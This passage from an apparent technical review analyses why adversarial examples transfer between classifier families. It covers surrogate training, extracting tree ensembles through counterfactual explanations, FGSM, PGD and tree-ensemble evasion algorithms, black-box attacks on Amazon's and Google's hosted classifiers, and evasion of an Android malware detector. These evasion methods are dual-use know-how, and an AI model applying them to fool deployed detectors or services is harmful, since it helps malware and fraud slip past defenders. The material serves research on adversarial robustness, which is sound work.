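The failure more likely comes from the choice of added points or from the training than from a limit on what SVMs can represent. Multi-class logistic regression and a set of ten linear SVMs both compute one linear score per class and choose the highest, so the SVMs could in principle copy a logistic regression target exactly. Papernot and colleagues recommend trying other ways to choose the points. The 12% is therefore weak evidence of how SVMs would do as surrogates when the attacker trains them on ordinary data.

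The match rate also doesn't directly measure how often an attack succeeds. It measures how often the two models agree on normal test digits, whereas a gradient attack depends on whether the same change to an input lowers both models' scores. An imperfect surrogate can therefore still produce effective adversarial examples. A digit classifier hosted by Amazon misclassified 96% of the examples made with ε = 0.3 on a logistic regression surrogate after 800 queries.

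### Copying a tree ensemble

More recent work has tried to imitate tree ensembles rather than single trees. Alevcan and colleagues trained a small network, with layers of 64 and 32 units, on the labels that a random forest of 200 trees gave to software files. The network classified 74.0% of the test files correctly, against 88.2% for the forest. Because there were only two classes, these accuracies imply a match rate between 62% and 86%. So the network was at best a moderately good copy of the forest, about as good as the digit surrogates above.

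An attacker can build a much closer copy if the target reveals more than a label. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) studies services that explain each decision with a counterfactual, the nearest input that would have received a different label. A bank might use one to show a rejected applicant what changes would have led to approval. For a tree ensemble, the counterfactual reveals the exact position of a threshold.

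The algorithm starts with the whole input space as one box and requests the counterfactual of the box's centre, which is the nearest point with a different label. Suppose there are two features between 0 and 1, the centre is (0.5, 0.5), and its counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4). The target must then have a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature, so the algorithm splits the box there and repeats the process on both parts. A box is finished when it contains no point with a different label. Once every box is finished, the copy gives the same label as the target for every possible input.

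On COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants' records, Khouna and colleagues needed between 74 and 148 queries on average to copy forests of 5 to 100 trees exactly. The number of trees made little difference, because large forests contain many redundant splits. However, the data were unusually easy, with only five features, three of them binary. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the number of boxes that the thresholds can form, which is 2^784 for 784 pixels with one threshold each. The attacker must also be able to request the nearest counterfactual within a chosen box, which an ordinary explanation service may not allow.

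Khouna and colleagues also tested older methods that train an ordinary surrogate on the labels and counterfactuals. With these methods, tree and forest surrogates consistently matched tree-based targets better than a neural network did, because their boundaries, like the targets', are made of axis-parallel steps. Knowing the target's exact settings, such as its maximum depth, did not help further and sometimes slowed the surrogate's progress.

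A surrogate can match a tree's predictions on most test data and still differ greatly from the tree elsewhere. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, notes that normal test inputs may never reach some of a tree's branches. It recommends also checking agreement on points drawn uniformly from the whole input space, as Khouna and colleagues did. This matters for transfer because an adversarial example may fall in a region with few normal inputs.

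### Neural networks: FGSM and PGD

With a trained surrogate, the attacker can compute adversarial examples without contacting the target again. For a network, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

L is the loss, which is large when the network f assigns a low probability to the correct class y. The gradient shows whether increasing or decreasing each feature would raise the loss, and FGSM moves every feature by the full ε in that direction. Values outside the valid range, such as negative brightness, are clipped to the nearest limit. The perturbation is dense because it changes every feature except those with a gradient of exactly zero and those already at a limit that the step would cross.

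For a linear model, no other perturbation with the same ℓ∞ budget lowers the score by more. For a network, FGSM is an approximation, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore recomputes it after every small step:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Proj(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α·sign(∇ₓL(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)))

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves any feature that has gone further than ε from its original value back to that limit. Alevcan and colleagues took ten steps of ε/4, so their PGD needed ten gradients where FGSM needed one. For an ℓ2 budget, PGD usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total perturbation whenever it exceeds the budget.

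If a feature's gradient keeps the same sign, four PGD steps of ε/4 bring the feature to the limit, where it stays. On a linear model this happens to every feature, so PGD ends at the same point as FGSM. On a neural network, some features change direction and finish inside the limit. In experiments by Alevcan and colleagues, the PGD perturbations had an ℓ2 norm about 21% smaller than the FGSM perturbations at the same ε. Two attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget can therefore differ in ℓ2 norm, and this can affect which one appears to transfer better.

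### Support vector machines: one step or many

A linear SVM needs no iteration, because its gradient is the same everywhere. For a classifier with one linear SVM per class, Papernot and colleagues compute

x′ = x − ε·w_k/‖w_k‖

where w_k is the weight vector of the SVM for the correct class k. The step has an ℓ2 length of exactly ε and costs almost nothing to compute. It changes every feature with a nonzero weight, but in proportion to that weight, whereas FGSM changes all features equally.

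With two classes, this step is the shortest route to the boundary, which is |g(x)|/‖w‖ away. With ten classes, it usually isn't the shortest, because the label changes as soon as any other class j scores higher than the correct class k, and the shortest way to achieve that is a step along w_j − w_k, which lowers k's score while raising j's. The simpler formula only lowers the correct class's score. It is quick to compute, but its perturbations are larger than necessary.

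Here ε limits the ℓ2 norm, so its values are not comparable with those for FGSM. Papernot and colleagues found that ε = 1.5 almost always fooled SVMs trained on 10,000 digits. To compare model families, they raised ε to 5 so that the perturbations had the same average ℓ1 norm as those of FGSM with ε = 0.25. They give this norm as 11.5%, presumably of the largest possible change.

An attack on a kernel SVM requires repeated steps because the SVM's gradient changes direction as the input moves. With the RBF kernel, the gradient combines the directions between the input and each support vector, and nearby support vectors have the most influence. To lower the score of a positive input, the attack moves it away from nearby positive support vectors and towards nearby negative ones. With a polynomial kernel, K = (x·xᵢ + c)^p, each support vector contributes its own coordinates xᵢ, multiplied by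 p(x·xᵢ + c)^(p−1) and by its class and weight. With either kernel, every step requires a calculation for each support vector, which can be slow if there are thousands.

Far from all its support vectors, an RBF SVM has almost no gradient. With γ = 1, for example, a support vector at a distance of 3 has a kernel value of exp(−9), or about 0.0001. To escape such flat regions, Biggio and colleagues added their pull towards known harmless files, so that the attack minimises

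g(x) − (λ/n)·Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

instead of the score g(x) alone. The sum runs over n of these files and is large when x resembles some of them. The constant h sets how close counts as similar, and λ sets how much resemblance matters. With this term, the attack evaded an RBF SVM with γ = 1 far more often. Against a linear SVM it did worse for the same number of changes, because the gradient already pointed the right way and the extra term led the attack off course.

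The term also changes what the examples look like. When Biggio and colleagues altered a 3 so that a linear SVM would classify it as a 7, the plain attack produced an image that barely resembled a 7. With the extra term, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. A surrogate has little training data far from normal inputs, so its score there is a poor guide to the target's. The term helps a transfer attack by keeping examples similar to real harmless files, where the surrogate is more reliable.

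All these formulas assume that features can change by any amount, but keyword counts can only change by whole numbers. So at each step, Biggio and colleagues choose the allowed change that lines up best with the gradient.

### Trees: a search for another leaf

To fool a single decision tree, the attacker has to change the input so that it reaches a leaf of a different class. Papernot and colleagues start at the leaf the input reaches, go up one branching point, and search the other branch for a leaf of another class. If there is none, they go up another level and search again. Once they find one, they change only the features whose tests send the input away from that leaf.

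This takes a fraction of a second and changes very few features. On the digits, the average ℓ1 norm was 1.05%, about a tenth of that of the other attacks, and the method has no ε with which to increase it. It doesn't find the smallest change either, as two neighbouring leaves in the tree may be far apart in the input space. To find the smallest change, an attacker can measure the distance from the input to the box of every leaf with a different class, which is still quick for one tree. (Papernot and colleagues treated the nearest-neighbour classifier differently. They replaced its abrupt choice of the closest training point with a smooth weighted average and applied FGSM to that.)

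A tree ensemble is much harder to attack than a single tree, because the attacker has to change the sum of all the trees' outputs. Moving a feature across a threshold in one tree may also move it across thresholds in many others, and some of those changes may raise the score the attacker is trying to lower. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved that even deciding whether an ensemble gives any input a positive score is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

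The proof turns a well-known logic problem into an ensemble. The problem is to decide whether a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C", can all be true at once. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and a large negative number if it is false. The sum of the outputs is positive only if every clause is true, so a method that could always quickly find an input that makes the sum positive would also solve the logic problem quickly.

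The smallest perturbation is often easier to find for ensembles trained on real data than in the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues find it with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each threshold test and each leaf has its own variable. The constraints ensure that each tree has exactly one active leaf, that this leaf fits the outcomes of the tests above it, and that the tests are consistent with one another, so that a feature below 0.3 is also below 0.5. A further constraint requires the leaf values to add up to a prediction of the wrong class. A standard solver then finds the solution closest to the original input under the attacker's chosen norm.

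The adversarial example passes each threshold it crosses by only 0.0001. The ensemble's output doesn't change until the next threshold, so going further would only make the perturbation larger. Kantchelian and colleagues had no exact method for an RBF SVM or a network with sigmoid-type units, so they used gradient descent, which may miss smaller perturbations.

Heuristic methods are faster than exact ones but don't guarantee the smallest change. Kantchelian and colleagues use one that repeatedly changes whichever single feature shifts the score most, until the label flips. This suits an attacker who wants to change as few features as possible, however much each one changes. The method is fast enough that they used it to generate more than 11 million examples for training a more robust ensemble.

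The attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) works in the opposite direction, starting with an input that already fools the ensemble, usually far from the original, and moving it closer. At each step it tries changing the active leaf in one tree and keeps the closest result that still fools the ensemble. It stops when no such change brings the input closer to the original. The table compares this attack with the exact attack on boosted trees. Sizes are average ℓ∞ norms on features scaled from 0 to 1, and times are per example.

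| Data | Exact: size | Exact: time | Heuristic: size | Heuristic: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.013 s | 0.235 | 0.001 s |
| Forest cover types | 0.028 | 10 min | 0.032 | 0.038 s |
| MNIST digits | 0.014 | 375 s | 0.029 | 0.237 s |
| Particle collisions | 0.004 | 52 min | 0.004 | 0.036 s |

On the digits, the heuristic attack was about 1,600 times faster, but its perturbations were twice as large. On the particle data, it was almost 90,000 times faster and its perturbations were practically the same size. Zhang and colleagues also tried SignOPT, an attack that uses only the ensemble's labels. It took 3.7 seconds per digit and needed a perturbation of 0.195, about 14 times the minimum. Such attacks follow the boundary in small continuous steps and easily get stuck in one of its corners.

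Attack time also depends on the type of tree ensemble. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, timed attacks on 10,000 inputs from each of ten data sets. The exact method took 20 minutes to attack boosted trees that separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and 2.7 hours to attack a random forest for the same task. A heuristic called Veritas took 1.1 minutes for the boosted trees and 3.7 minutes for the forest. On six of the ten data sets, the exact attack on the forest hadn't finished after six hours.

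The exact attack minimizes the size of the perturbation, so it is better for measuring an ensemble's robustness. Veritas instead maximizes the ensemble's confidence in the wrong class, which makes it the more natural choice for transfer.

Both attacks repeatedly change the same few features. On digits and spam web pages, Cascioli and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples, even though they limited the ℓ∞ norm, which does not penalize changing additional features. A gradient attack under the same limit would change nearly all of them. Cascioli and colleagues used this pattern to speed up the search by allowing changes only to the features changed most often in earlier examples, on average 19% of the total. The restricted search still succeeded in about 94% of the cases where a full search would have.

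### One input attacked on two models

A small example shows how these methods affect transfer. A linear SVM scores an input with features a and b as 3a + 4b − 3, and a decision tree tests only whether a is greater than 0.55. Both models classify the input (0.6, 0.4) as positive, with an SVM score of 0.4.

The SVM's weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so an ℓ2 step of 0.1 in the opposite direction changes the input by (−0.06, −0.08). The smallest successful attack on the tree only lowers *a* to just below 0.55.

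| Input | Made on | ℓ2 change | SVM score | Label from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | Original | 0 | 0.4 | Positive |
| (0.54, 0.32) | SVM | 0.1 | −0.1 | Negative |
| (0.549, 0.4) | Tree | 0.051 | 0.247 | Negative |
| (0.5, 0.4) | Tree | 0.1 | 0.1 | Negative |

The example made on the SVM fools both models, while the one made on the tree fools only the tree. Even when the attacker uses the whole budget of 0.1 to lower a, the SVM still classifies the input as positive (last row), so the smaller change in the tree's example isn't the only reason it fails to transfer. The attack on the tree doesn't change b, which has no effect on the tree but has the larger weight in the SVM. The attack on the SVM changes both features, including the one the tree tests.

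A minimum-distance attack on the SVM would not fool the tree, because a step of 0.08 reaches the SVM's boundary but the tree's label doesn't change until the step exceeds about 0.083.

Swapping the source and the target can therefore change whether an attack transfers, but this one case doesn't show that SVMs are always the better source. If the tree's threshold is 0.45 instead of 0.55, the smallest attack on the tree lowers a by 0.151, to 0.449. The SVM's score is then −0.053, so the attack fools both models. A step of the same length against the SVM's weights leaves a at about 0.51, above the new threshold, and fools only the SVM.

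## The 2016 digit experiment that first compared the families

Papernot and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison as in the last example, but on real images and with five learning methods, each serving as both source and target. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) restate the main conclusion in their survey *Adversarial Examples*. Logistic regression, SVMs and decision trees are more vulnerable to examples from other families than neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers are. This is a fair description of the models tested, but it is much less certain as a claim about the families, because the experiment's design could also explain most of the differences.

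### Five classifiers and a vote

All the models sort MNIST digits into ten classes. Papernot and colleagues trained them on up to 50,000 images and made every adversarial example from the 10,000 test images. They chose:

- a neural network with four convolutional layers, two further layers of 100 units each and an output layer;
- multi-class logistic regression;
- a linear SVM for each digit;
- a single decision tree;
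- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image.

A convolutional layer slides small filters, here 3 × 3 pixels, across the image, so it uses which pixels lie next to each other. The other four models treat an image as a list of 784 numbers and would do equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way.

A sixth classifier takes a vote among these five. Papernot and colleagues call it an ensemble, but it has little in common with a tree ensemble, since only one of its members is a tree. The experiment included no random forests, boosted trees or kernel SVMs.

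Papernot and colleagues attacked the network, logistic regression and the smoothed nearest-neighbour classifier with FGSM, the SVM with the single step, and the tree with the leaf search. They formally define transfer as the number of inputs whose label from the target changes under the perturbation, but their matrices give the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. That share includes digits that the target would have misclassified without the perturbation, and its denominator includes examples that did not fool the model they were made on.

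### Transfer within each family

For the first set of matrices, Papernot and colleagues split the training images into five separate parts of 10,000 and trained one model of each kind on each part, for 25 models in all. They then tested the adversarial examples made using each model against the other four models of its kind.

Logistic regression was the most vulnerable, with transfer rates above 94% between every pair of models. Between neural networks, the rate was at least 49%. SVMs, trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers also misclassified some adversarial examples made for other models of the same type, but the gap between a model's error rates on its own examples and on those was wider.

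*Defense Against the Dark Arts* shows two logistic regression models, trained to separate 3s from 7s on different subsets of MNIST, that ended up with similar weights. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so two such models produce nearly the same perturbation for the same digit, which explains the figure for logistic regression.

The 49% figure applies to five networks that share one architecture and differ mainly in their training data. Serban and colleagues also count networks with different architectures as one family, because they treat the number of layers as just another setting. Transfer between networks in that wider family could be lower than 49%.

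The apparent advantage of the SVMs is more doubtful. Papernot and colleagues tuned each attack until it fooled its own model almost every time, which took ε = 0.3 for FGSM, used on logistic regression, and ε = 1.5 for the SVM attack. An SVM attack at ε = 5 matches FGSM at ε = 0.25 in average ℓ1 norm, so the SVM perturbations were only about a quarter as large as the logistic regression ones. Smaller perturbations are less likely to cross a second model's boundary where it differs from the first's. We can't tell from these matrices whether SVMs share fewer weaknesses than logistic regression models do or whether their examples transferred less because the perturbations were smaller.

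This problem is worse for the trees, because their attack changes only what is needed to reach another leaf. But small perturbations don't explain why the nearest-neighbour classifier's examples transferred less well, because its attack used FGSM with the full ε of 0.3.

### Transfer across families

In the second experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training images and tested every source against every target. The perturbations had the matched ℓ1 norm of 11.5%, except the tree's, which averaged 1.05%. These are the main results:

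| Target | Source of the examples | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Logistic regression | 91.43% |
| Decision tree | Logistic regression | 87.42% |
| Decision tree | Range over the sources | 47.20–89.29% |
| Network | Range over the sources | 0.82–38.27% |
| Vote of all five | Logistic regression (highest rate) | 44.14% |

The decision tree was the most vulnerable target, and the neural network was the least. Adversarial examples crafted on logistic regression fooled every target except the network more often than examples crafted on the network did.

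The 91% transfer rate between logistic regression and the SVM is the kind of result most often quoted from this experiment, because it crosses from one learning method to another. However, both models are linear and learned their weights from the same images, so the high rate is weak evidence about transfer between models with differently shaped boundaries. The 87% rate against the tree is better evidence for that.

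But the direction of the perturbation may not explain all of the tree's errors. If the ℓ1 percentages are shares of the largest possible change, an average of 11.5% at ε = 0.25 means that FGSM changed about 46% of the pixels, or about 360. The rest were presumably mostly black pixels that the attack tried to darken further. Changing that many pixels can send an image down the wrong branch almost regardless of the direction of the change. Papernot and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size, which would have shown how many of the errors did not depend on direction.

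The network's low error rates need the most careful interpretation. Their range, 0.82% to 38.27%, appears to include examples made on the network itself. If so, even the direct attack fooled the network at most 38.27% of the time. In the first experiment, FGSM examples fooled the network they were made on almost every time, with a budget only a fifth larger but against networks trained on a fifth as many digits. So the network's resistance depended heavily on the budget, the training set or both, and some of the apparent poor transfer reflects an attack that was weak even when aimed directly at the network. PGD would have been a stronger test.

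The weak direct attack also puts the network at a disadvantage as a source. More than 60% of the examples made on the network didn't fool even that network, but they are still included in the matrix's rates for fooling the other models. FGSM does far more damage to logistic regression, whose scores are linear. The comparison used the same perturbation size for every source, but the attack didn't work equally well on all of them. The results show that logistic regression is a good surrogate for FGSM on digits, but not that networks are poor surrogates.

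The tree's row has the opposite fault, in that its examples were changed very little. Over 784 pixels, an average change of 11.5% adds up to about 90 units of brightness, while the tree's 1.05% adds up to about 8. The tree's examples are the most likely source of the 0.82% at the bottom of the network's range. That is roughly the error rate of a good convolutional network on unaltered MNIST digits, so the examples behind it had almost no effect. A tree might still be a usable surrogate with an attack that uses all of the allowed change, such as Veritas.

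There are two more reasons not to read the matrix as a ranking of families. First, all its models learned from the same 50,000 images, whereas the first experiment kept the training data separate, so the within-family and cross-family rates are not comparable. Second, each family had only one model, trained once. The network was the only model with convolutional layers, the only one with several layers, and very probably the most accurate on clean digits. Any of these differences could explain its lower error. Adding a fully connected network or a second SVM with a curved boundary to the matrix would have helped to separate these explanations.

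Serban and colleagues add that MNIST images are small and comparatively easy to classify. Papernot and colleagues had a good reason to choose MNIST, since all five methods do at least reasonably well on it, but results on it may not carry over to harder tasks.

### Why the vote failed

A vote among five different models misclassified 44% of the adversarial examples made on logistic regression. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to the vulnerability of the individual models.

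Suppose the network and the nearest-neighbour classifier both label an altered 3 correctly. The other three models can outvote them only if all three choose the same wrong digit. If logistic regression and the SVM choose 8 and the tree chooses 5, the result is a tie between 3 and 8. The vote therefore fails less often than its weakest members do, at 44% compared with 91% and 87%. But logistic regression and the linear SVM are so similar that they often err together, so an attacker who fools one can often fool the other with little extra effort.

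The vote also did worse than its best member, the network, which was wrong at most 38% of the time on the same examples. A defender would have done better using the network alone. None of the examples were designed to fool the vote, so an attacker could push its error rate above 44%. Papernot and colleagues had no method for attacking the vote directly, so it has no row in the matrix. The result is evidence against adding weak models to a strong one, but it doesn't show how a vote among five models as resistant as the network would have fared.

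### The attacks on Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues then attacked two commercial services that trained and hosted classifiers for their customers. They uploaded the MNIST training images to each service and let it choose the model. Amazon's classifier labelled 92.17% of the test digits correctly, and Google's labelled 92%. The researchers trained surrogates on labels they obtained by querying these classifiers, then submitted 10,000 FGSM examples with ε = 0.3.

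The table shows the percentage of these examples that each service misclassified. The middle row gives the results with the alternating steps and the limit on new queries.

| Queries | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000 | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
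| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

The services' errors without an attack hardly affect these numbers. Even if every digit that Amazon's classifier got wrong before the attack stayed wrong, its 96.19% means the attack fooled it on about 96% of the digits it had got right. The same calculation for Google's 88.94% gives 88%.

After the attack, the researchers found a page in Amazon's documentation stating that the service used multinomial logistic regression. The logistic regression surrogate therefore belonged to the same family as its target, and transfer rates between such models had already exceeded 94% in the first experiment. This made Amazon's classifier about the easiest target the attacker could have met. It was still a real black-box attack, because the attacker didn't know which model Amazon used, but the 96% result is weak evidence about transfer across families.

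The network surrogate is more informative because its adversarial examples had to transfer to a different family when used against Amazon. With 800 queries it reached 87%, compared with 96% for the logistic regression surrogate, and with 6,400 it had caught up. Extra queries barely helped the logistic regression surrogate, which had probably learned most of what it could about a target of its own kind from the first 800.

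Google had not disclosed its method. Papernot and colleagues suspect a shallow model there too. The accuracy of 92% is consistent with this, since it is almost the same as Amazon's and well below what a convolutional network achieves on these digits. Neither surrogate was consistently better at Google. Logistic regression led by 4 points with 800 queries and by 6 in the middle row, while the network led by 5 with 6,400 queries. I would not choose a surrogate based on these gaps, because they come from single runs.

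Papernot and colleagues also tried a defence by adding the adversarial examples to the training images and having Google train a new classifier, which labelled 91.25% of the clean digits correctly. Examples from a new neural network surrogate fooled it 94.2% of the time after 800 queries and 100% of the time after 6,400. They attribute this to shallow models being unable to learn to resist adversarial examples, although they couldn't check what kind of model Google had trained.

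From these results, they conclude that machine learning methods are vulnerable to such attacks "regardless of their structure". The attacks on the two services don't support such a broad claim, because one target was linear and the other probably was too. An earlier attack had fooled MetaMind, a deep learning service, but it used a neural network as the surrogate, so it also showed transfer within a family.

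### Margins and differentiability

Papernot and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons why adversarial examples transfer less within some families. SVMs might benefit from training that maximises the margin, while decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers might benefit from not being differentiable.

The paper's own cross-family results count against the second explanation, because differentiability doesn't separate the vulnerable targets from the resistant ones. The tree, which isn't differentiable, was the most vulnerable target, but logistic regression, which is differentiable, was also among the vulnerable models. The resistant models included both the network, which is differentiable and was the least vulnerable, and the nearest-neighbour classifier, which isn't differentiable.

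There is also reason to expect this, since a transfer attack uses the surrogate's gradient, not the target's. Some later defences for neural networks had a similar problem. Serban and colleagues cite an analysis of nine defences from a 2018 conference, which found that seven suffered from gradient obfuscation, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

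The margin explanation is more plausible, because a wide margin puts a typical training point further from the boundary, and a small perturbation may not cross it. But the SVM still misclassified 91% of the logistic regression examples when the perturbations were larger, and the small perturbations in the first experiment could have produced the same pattern regardless of the margin.

Demontis and colleagues, who tested linear and RBF SVMs, random forests and networks, later traced transfer to three other quantities: the size of the target's gradient, its alignment with the surrogate's gradient, and how much the surrogate's loss varies when the training data change. The first is consistent with part of the margin explanation, because a linear SVM's gradient has length ‖w‖ and its margin has width 2/‖w‖, so a wider margin means a smaller gradient. However, the width depends on the constant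 C as well as the learning method, and an SVM with a large C may have a narrow margin.

All three researchers behind the 2016 experiment helped write a follow-up, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017). It found that the decision boundaries of different models tend to lie close together, even in arbitrary directions, which helps explain why transfer is so common. But it also found cases in which adversarial examples do not transfer, contrary to the 2016 hypothesis that transfer is consistently strong across machine learning methods.

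## Why a perturbation carries over from one model to another

Transfer matrices show how often adversarial examples carry over, but not why. Demontis and colleagues identified three factors that affect transfer. They derived two of them, gradient size and gradient alignment, from an approximate formula for how much a perturbation made on one model harms another. They gave a separate argument for the third, the instability of the surrogate model.

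### A linear estimate of the harm

Let ℓ be the target's loss and ∇ℓ its gradient at the original input x. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is roughly linear:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ

The attacker can't see ∇ℓ and has to choose δ using the surrogate's gradient, ∇ℓ̂. With an ℓ2 budget, the best choice on the surrogate is to spend the whole budget in the direction of that gradient, so δ = ε∇ℓ̂/‖∇ℓ̂‖. Putting this into the first formula gives the increase in the target's loss:

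Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · R

Here R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when the perturbation lowers the target's loss. In a direct attack R is 1, so the loss rises by ε‖∇ℓ‖, the most that any perturbation of that size can achieve under the linear approximation. The rise in loss depends on the direction of the surrogate's gradient but not on its size, which cancels out.

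Suppose the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4) and the target's is (4, 3), both of length 5. With ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.06, 0.08), and the target's loss rises by 0.06 × 4 + 0.08 × 3 = 0.48. A direct attack would raise it by 0.50, so the alignment is 0.96. If the target's gradient is (4, −3) instead, the two terms are 0.24 and −0.24, and the loss doesn't rise.

With the loss −y·g(x), the label flips only when the increase in loss exceeds the target's original score for the correct class. For a linear target, dividing both sides by the gradient size shows that the example transfers if ε·R, the budget times the alignment, is greater than the distance from x to the target's boundary. Poor alignment therefore has the same effect as a smaller budget. At an alignment of 0.25, an attacker needs four times the budget of a direct attack.

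The cosine between the gradients measures how well an attack transfers when the perturbation is limited in the ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker uses only the signs of the source gradient (3, 4) and increases both features by 0.1. This raises the loss of a target with gradient (4, −3) by 0.1, even though the cosine is zero. Under an ℓ1 budget of 0.1, the attacker changes only the second feature, and the target's loss falls by 0.3. Alignment is therefore a less exact guide to attacks that use FGSM or change only a few features.

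### The instability of the surrogate

The third factor is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given input across training sets drawn from the same source. If three training sets give losses of −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1, the variance is about 0.007. If they give −0.2, −1.0 and −1.8, the mean is the same but the variance is about 0.43. An attack moves the input towards a peak in the surrogate's loss. When the loss varies this much between training sets, that peak may result from the particular set used and be absent from the target's loss.

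The variance doesn't appear in the formula for Δℓ and is a rather indirect measure. Adding a different constant to each surrogate's score would increase the variance without changing any gradient, and so without changing any perturbation. A high variance is best read as a warning sign that the gradients may be unstable too.

### Tests on digits and Android malware

Demontis and colleagues tested this explanation on five kinds of differentiable model: linear SVMs, RBF SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (linear models fitted by least squares) and neural networks with two hidden layers. They trained a high-complexity version of each with weak regularisation and a low-complexity version with strong regularisation. For the RBF SVM, C was 100 in the high-complexity version and 1 in the low-complexity version. For the networks, the penalty on large weights was zero and 0.01 respectively.

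One task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with an ℓ2 budget limiting the perturbation. The other used Drebin, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each app is represented as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. The researchers kept the 5,000 most informative features, trained on 30,000 apps and attacked 1,000 malicious ones. The attacker could add up to 30 features but remove none. An attack succeeded if a detector set to flag 0.5% of legitimate apps missed the malicious app.

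The table shows error rates in percent. Each model is the target in the direct-attack columns and the surrogate in the transfer columns, where the rates are averaged over all the targets, including two random forests.

| Model | Complexity | Digits: direct, ε = 1 | Digits: transfer, ε = 2 | Digits: transfer, 20% of the data | Malware: direct, 5 changes | Malware: transfer, 30 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
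| Linear SVM | High | 96 | 22 | 41 | 98 | 43 |
| Linear SVM | Low | 19 | 69 | 64 | 27 | 62 |
| Logistic | High | 89 | 31 | 51 | 84 | 53 |
| Logistic | Low | 60 | 51 | 57 | 57 | 64 |
| Ridge | High | 100 | 21 | 18 | 99 | 25 |
| Ridge | Low | 83 | 43 | 39 | 34 | 44 |
| RBF SVM | High | 17 | 57 | 57 | 49 | 51 |
| RBF SVM | Low | 10 | 68 | 64 | 17 | 62 |
| Network | High | 31 | 56 | 55 | 57 | 58 |
| Network | Low | 21 | 66 | 58 | 35 | 62 |

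Within every family, the strongly regularised model was both the harder target and the better surrogate. On the digits, this order must have been the same in all ten repetitions for every family, because a two-sided binomial test gave p-values below 0.01, which is impossible if even one repetition differs. On the malware, the order among surrogates held in at least nine of ten repetitions.

A model's hyperparameters often mattered more than its family. Changing the regularization parameter C turned the linear SVM from one of the worst surrogates for digits into the best. It also took the SVM from almost no resistance at ε = 1 to fairly strong resistance.

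The attacker doesn't need much data either. With a fifth of the surrogate training set, about 1,180 digits, the low-complexity linear SVM still reached 64%. The high-complexity linear SVM and logistic models did better with less data, probably because C multiplies a sum over the training points, so the same C regularises more strongly when there are fewer points. The ridge classifier doesn't fit this explanation, since its rate fell slightly.

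### How well alignment predicted transfer

If the formula is right, the ratio of transfer errors to direct-attack errors should follow the alignment. It did on the digits. Over all pairs of differentiable models, the correlation at ε = 1 was 0.91. A few pairs show the range:

| Surrogate | Target | Alignment | Transfer error | Direct error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, high | Linear SVM, high | 0.14 | 9% | 96% | 0.09 |
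| RBF SVM, low | Linear SVM, high | 0.30 | 25% | 96% | 0.26 |
| Linear SVM, low | Linear SVM, high | 0.32 | 28% | 96% | 0.29 |
| RBF SVM, low | Network, low | 0.78 | 14% | 21% | 0.67 |
| Linear SVM, low | Linear SVM, low | 0.88 | 14% | 19% | 0.74 |

The top row pairs two linear SVMs with identical settings and different training digits. The two were poorly aligned, and an RBF SVM was a much better surrogate for the target than the other linear SVM was. In the bottom row, alignment was excellent, but the target made few errors because it resisted even a direct attack at this budget.

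Demontis and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between gradient alignment and the similarity of the perturbations. A high correlation is to be expected, because the attack builds perturbations from gradients. Models with similar gradients should therefore produce similar perturbations, whether or not these fool any model.

On the malware data, the correlation between gradient alignment and the error ratio was lower, at 0.69. The attacker changed at most five features, but the cosine that measures alignment is computed over the whole gradient, including features the attacker never changes or isn't allowed to remove.

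The malware results also show poor transfer from one linear model to another. With 30 changes, examples made on the low-complexity ridge classifier fooled ridge targets at least 99% of the time but fooled the low-complexity linear SVM only 19% of the time. Even without an attack, 12% of malicious apps got past that SVM. The SVM wasn't robust, since examples from another SVM with the same settings fooled it 90% of the time. The alignment between the ridge classifier and the SVM was only 0.15. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for neural networks, that a low transfer rate may reflect a badly matched surrogate rather than a robust target.

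### Why regularised surrogates align better

It may seem odd that a strongly regularised SVM is the better surrogate even against a weakly regularised one. A simple model makes sense of it. Treat each gradient as the sum of a part s that every training set produces and a part n that is peculiar to one training set. In a space of many dimensions, the peculiar parts of two models are nearly at right angles to each other and to s. The alignment of two models with the same settings is then

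‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖n‖²)

which falls as n grows. For two models with different settings but the same direction of s, the alignment is the square root of the product of their two same-setting alignments.

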